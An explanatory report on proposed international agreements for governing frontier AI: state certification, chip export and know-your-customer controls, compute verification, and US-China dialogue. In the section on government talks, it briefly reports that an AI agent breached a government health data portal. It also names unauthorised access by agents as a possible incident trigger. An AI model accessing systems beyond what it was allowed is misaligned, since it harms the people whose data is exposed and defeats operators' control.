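Public statements can overstate how much regulation drives developers away. A company that opposes a bill has a reason to predict departures even if it doesn't expect them, and one that moves for cheaper land or lower taxes may prefer to blame a regulator. Leases, staff locations and the sites of large training runs would be better evidence, but developers publish little of this information.

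## Could an agreement among states cover the developers that remain outside?

A rule in one country can push an activity into another, as American chip controls pushed some Chinese training runs to Malaysia. If enough countries adopted the same rule, developers would have fewer places to go. Researchers have proposed several agreements of this kind since 2023. Most use trade as the incentive, so a state would have to regulate its AI developers if it wanted to buy chips and sell AI products freely.

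### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies, by checking whether each state's laws and regulators met a minimum standard. National regulators would still inspect developers, so a leading laboratory would not have to show its methods to foreign officials.

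In one version, a certified state would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train and release any model above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, and another to operate as a developer of such models. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not serve unlicensed developers. DeepSeek's V3 would have needed a licence because its training compute exceeded this threshold, although it was well below the EU's threshold.

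The design gives states several reasons to join:

- Members would bar imports of products made with AI from uncertified states. Developers there would lose customers in every member state, so they would want their own government to seek certification.
- Members would refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states, which matters most to a state that cannot make its own.
- Members would have to write both bars into their own law to keep their certificates. Normally each state would rather leave the cost of punishing an outsider to others, but here a member that kept trading with one would risk its own certificate.
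- The organisation would inspect companies for any state that asked, so a small country would not need to build an expert regulator.

Civil aviation works similarly. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets standards and audits states, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if the country falls short. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the agency's standards, so it already takes part in such a system, though in an industry with far less military rivalry.

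The incentives would be weak at first, when only a few markets were closed to outsiders. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, argues that a few major players could still start the system and draw in the rest. The full report concedes that the system could also collapse if a few key markets left. It cites a review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), which found that treaties with trade or financial enforcement were the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may accept such enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, so the finding may overstate the effect of trade bars.

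The proposal, like the EU AI Act, excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so state laboratories that build such AI would remain outside the agreement even if their governments joined.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes combining the threat of exclusion with rewards for members. Members would regulate frontier AI to a common safety standard, share its benefits with states that would otherwise gain little, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. The shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation and might include subsidised access to models, computing power to run them, help adapting them to local needs, or cash.

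The form of the benefit matters because a state might take it and then leave the agreement. Members could cut off access to a hosted model or rented chips on the day a state left, but they could not take back chips or weights they had handed over.

A central organisation would set the standards, and members would put them into national law. Inspectors, reviewers from other member states and national intelligence services would look for violations. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe considers this a serious threat because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. But he admits that the plan works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that sees its leading laboratory as a security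 asset may be lenient with it.

### Customer checks as a treaty duty

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that companies renting out computing power be required to find out who their customers are, as banks are. A provider would identify any customer above a computing threshold, verify its owners, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The threshold would start at roughly the computing used to train GPT-4, so that only a handful of customers would reach it. This allows more precise control than a ban on chip sales because a provider can suspend a customer at any time, while exported chips are hard to recover.

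They designed the scheme for the United States but warned that a purely American version could push customers towards countries with looser rules. If a treaty required it, the scheme would narrow two gaps in the November 2026 remote-access rule. Data centres in Texas would have to check their Chinese customers too, and operators could compare records to find a laboratory that had split its rentals among several companies. Competition law may stop rivals from sharing customer data. One possible solution is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the others.

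The banking record suggests that such a duty needs penalties. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, but some customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 threshold.

Designs from 2025 go further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines customer checks with chips that automatically report large-scale use to an oversight body. Providers would have to refuse unverified customers whose use exceeds a set threshold. The system, which the paper calls a "pause button", could also halt large training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty. Under the treaty, models above a computing threshold would undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development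 if the risks were unacceptable.

### Would Malaysia join?

Malaysia has large data centres, many of them with Chinese tenants, but no leading AI developer. Its decision to join would depend heavily on whether members sold chips to non-members.

| Interest | If Malaysia joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | Loses those that fail the checks | Keeps them, and may gain customers that members turn away |
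| Cost of regulation | Pays for inspections or asks the international body to do them | Sets its own rules |
| Sales to members | Open | Barred for products made with uncertified AI |
| Shared benefits and a say in the standards | Yes | No |
| New chips, if supply does not depend on membership | Available | Equally available |
| New chips, if supply depends on membership | Available | Only from non-members or smugglers |

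Suppose data centres in a state outside the agreement earn $10 billion a year, and 40 per cent of that comes from tenants who would fail the checks. If the state can get chips whether or not it joins, joining would cost $4 billion a year, and the shared benefits would have to be very generous to make up for that.

Now suppose that only members can buy chips, and that a fifth of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Over five years, the data centres would earn:

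outside: 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = $30 billion

inside: 6 × 5 = $30 billion

These invented figures leave out growth and the cost of inspections. A government that looked only five years ahead would have no financial reason to prefer joining or staying out. After that, the outsider would have almost no working chips left, while the member would still earn $6 billion a year. Making chip supply conditional on membership therefore gives a state that plans to expand a strong incentive to join, but would do little to persuade a government that needs the rent now. The incentive would be weaker still if Huawei could supply replacement chips.

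Malaysia already needs an American licence for advanced chips, but BIS's criteria for granting one do not include AI safety rules. The AI Diffusion Rule did not place countries in a better tier for having safety laws either. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, recommended further partnership with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing. Those conditions protect chips and the American lead, but a safety agreement would also have to govern what customers do with the chips.

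There is some evidence that access to technology can bring unlikely partners together. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion article, points out that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours in January. But a state gives up much less by joining a diplomatic framework than by turning away paying tenants.

### A state with its own developers and chips

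China is the hardest case because it could keep developing frontier AI outside an agreement. Refusing to sell it chips would slow its developers while Huawei's output was small, but the threat would weaken as China made more of its own chips. O'Keefe accepts that his plan would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside.

An import bar would give members more lasting influence over China, because Chinese companies need foreign customers. But in Trager and colleagues' version, any AI that helped develop a product would have to come from a certified state. Customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used DeepSeek to design a phone, and American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models would also break the rule. Members could more realistically bar Chinese AI services and products that contain a Chinese model, but this would put less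 pressure on Beijing. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

The alternative is to admit China. At present, the hypothetical Beijing laboratory cannot get H100s by making its models safer, but it might if China were a member. However, Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports. If the United States still objected on military grounds to selling China the best chips, China would accept inspections and get little hardware in return.

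The United States would also be a hard case. It has no licensing system for frontier models, so it could not currently pass the three-licence test. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips or chipmaking machines from it, but both depend on American military protection. An agreement could therefore bind the two leading AI states only if both wanted it, for example because each feared an accident or attack involving the other's models.

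### What inspectors would have to verify

A state that accepted limits would want proof that others were complying. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were, what they were being used for and how much total computing power each developer used.

Location is the easiest of these to check. A trusted server can send a coded request to a chip and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

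maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Bangkok gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. The chip needs a secret key so that another machine cannot reply in its place. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places, according to Chatham House. However, an unauthorised customer can still use a chip that is in an authorised place.

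How chips are used is harder to verify. A provider knows what chips a customer has rented and how they are connected, which helps to distinguish a large training run from ordinary use, but training a model and running it for millions of users can both require intensive computing. The provider usually cannot see the customer's code or data, and some providers design their services so that they cannot look. Researchers have proposed "proof of training", in which a developer would demonstrate what its chips had computed without revealing its secrets, but it is not yet a routine commercial tool. O'Keefe warns that nobody knows how well hardware checks would withstand a well-resourced adversary.

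Measuring the total is simple within one company, because providers bill by the chip-hour. At the H100's theoretical peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, or about 14 million and 22 million chip-hours. They caution that a whole project may use two to four times as much computing as the final training run, so inspectors would have to decide what to count.

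To cover a whole country, the international body could keep a register of chips with unique identification numbers, as Trager and colleagues suggest. The register would have to include Chinese-made and smuggled chips, which their owners have strong reasons to hide. Outside estimates of China's computing power in 2026 differ by a factor of about two, so a secret cluster large enough to train a frontier model could go unnoticed. Existing methods could therefore support an agreement on rented chips among cooperative states, but not yet a strict cap on a rival's total computing power.

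### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments have coordinated export controls since the early Cold War. The United States and its allies did so through COCOM, a committee whose members could veto one another's sensitive exports to communist countries. Even so, in the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers.

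COCOM closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its 42 members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence, so a member may sell to a buyer that another has refused. Some other export-control groups discourage this through a "no undercut" policy, which Trager and colleagues recommend for AI.

Wassenaar changes its lists only by consensus, and Russia is a member. A single objection can block an update, and the chance of one grows with membership. If each of 42 members independently had a 2 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass with probability:

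0.98^42 ≈ 43%

The calculation shows why large groups struggle even when almost everyone agrees, although real objections are not independent. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, adding new technologies became much harder. By 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other members were adopting similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology through their own laws instead.

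An AI agreement would need faster decisions, because better algorithms can make a computing threshold obsolete within a few years. Majority voting would prevent a single state from blocking changes, but powerful states might refuse to join a body that could outvote them. One compromise is to weight votes. Another is to reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced technology, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. The more recent export controls suggest that the most realistic start is a small group of states acting through national laws, although it would not include China.

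### How far governments have gone

The United States and China agreed to talks on AI during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". Neither announcement limits what developers may build, sets up inspections or defines an incident.

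On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the quoted remarks do not establish that the planned November session took place.

The incident channel also depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree when to notify each other. He suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to computer systems in either country could be one trigger. Australia has already reported a breach of this kind, saying that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. The United States still has no general federal duty to report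 AI incidents, so Washington might learn of one too late to warn Beijing.

Chris McGuire told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that current relations allow. The talks are also part of a wider bargain over trade. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November, so a tariff dispute in January could disrupt the dialogue.

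In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for external evaluators inside laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). These promises do not bind Chinese laboratories, and either American company can withdraw its promise.

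President Trump has resisted binding limits. NDTV Profit reports that the accord he and six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and legally unenforceable. He has also vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

Other governments do not yet have a common standard either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the jurisdictions regulate similar subjects but differ in almost everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose AI they regulate, only the EU and South Korea use both a property of the model and a numerical threshold. An international body could try to certify that different laws achieve the same result, but it would first need agreement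 on the result. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) discusses a looser arrangement of several overlapping institutions. This may be easier to create because governments would not have to settle everything at once, but it could leave more gaps between the institutions.

### Would an agreement entrench the leaders or create rivals?

Critics of chip restrictions worry that the states that design and make chips would decide who else may develop AI. Even friendly governments dislike being ranked this way. Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO members, objected to the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*. Licences could also protect established companies, since OpenAI can afford compliance staff more easily than a new competitor can. The proposals come partly from people with links to the industry. Two people who worked at Microsoft helped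 write the certification proposal, and O'Keefe discloses that he used to work at OpenAI.

Supporters reply that high thresholds would exempt almost every start-up, and that open membership would treat states better than current American licences do. Malaysia would know what it had to do to get chips, and could vote on the rules. This answers much of the objection if members also guarantee supply to any state that meets the conditions. Without that guarantee, Washington could still refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to safety. It can also cut off foreign customers suddenly, as its June order against Anthropic's models showed. Chatham House therefore advises middle powers to spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded states so that no single government controls every layer.

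The threat of exclusion could also push outsiders to build their own supply chain, as China is already doing. An agreement would do little to change China's plans, but it could give Huawei new customers among states that failed certification. Supporters can argue that most states would find it easier to join than to build a chip industry. That is true of Malaysia, but less so of a large country such as India, which could combine its own chip designs with Chinese manufacturing if it considered the terms unfair. To keep such countries in the agreement, members would probably have to offer them secure access to chips and real influence over the standards before alternatives became good enough to make leaving attractive.
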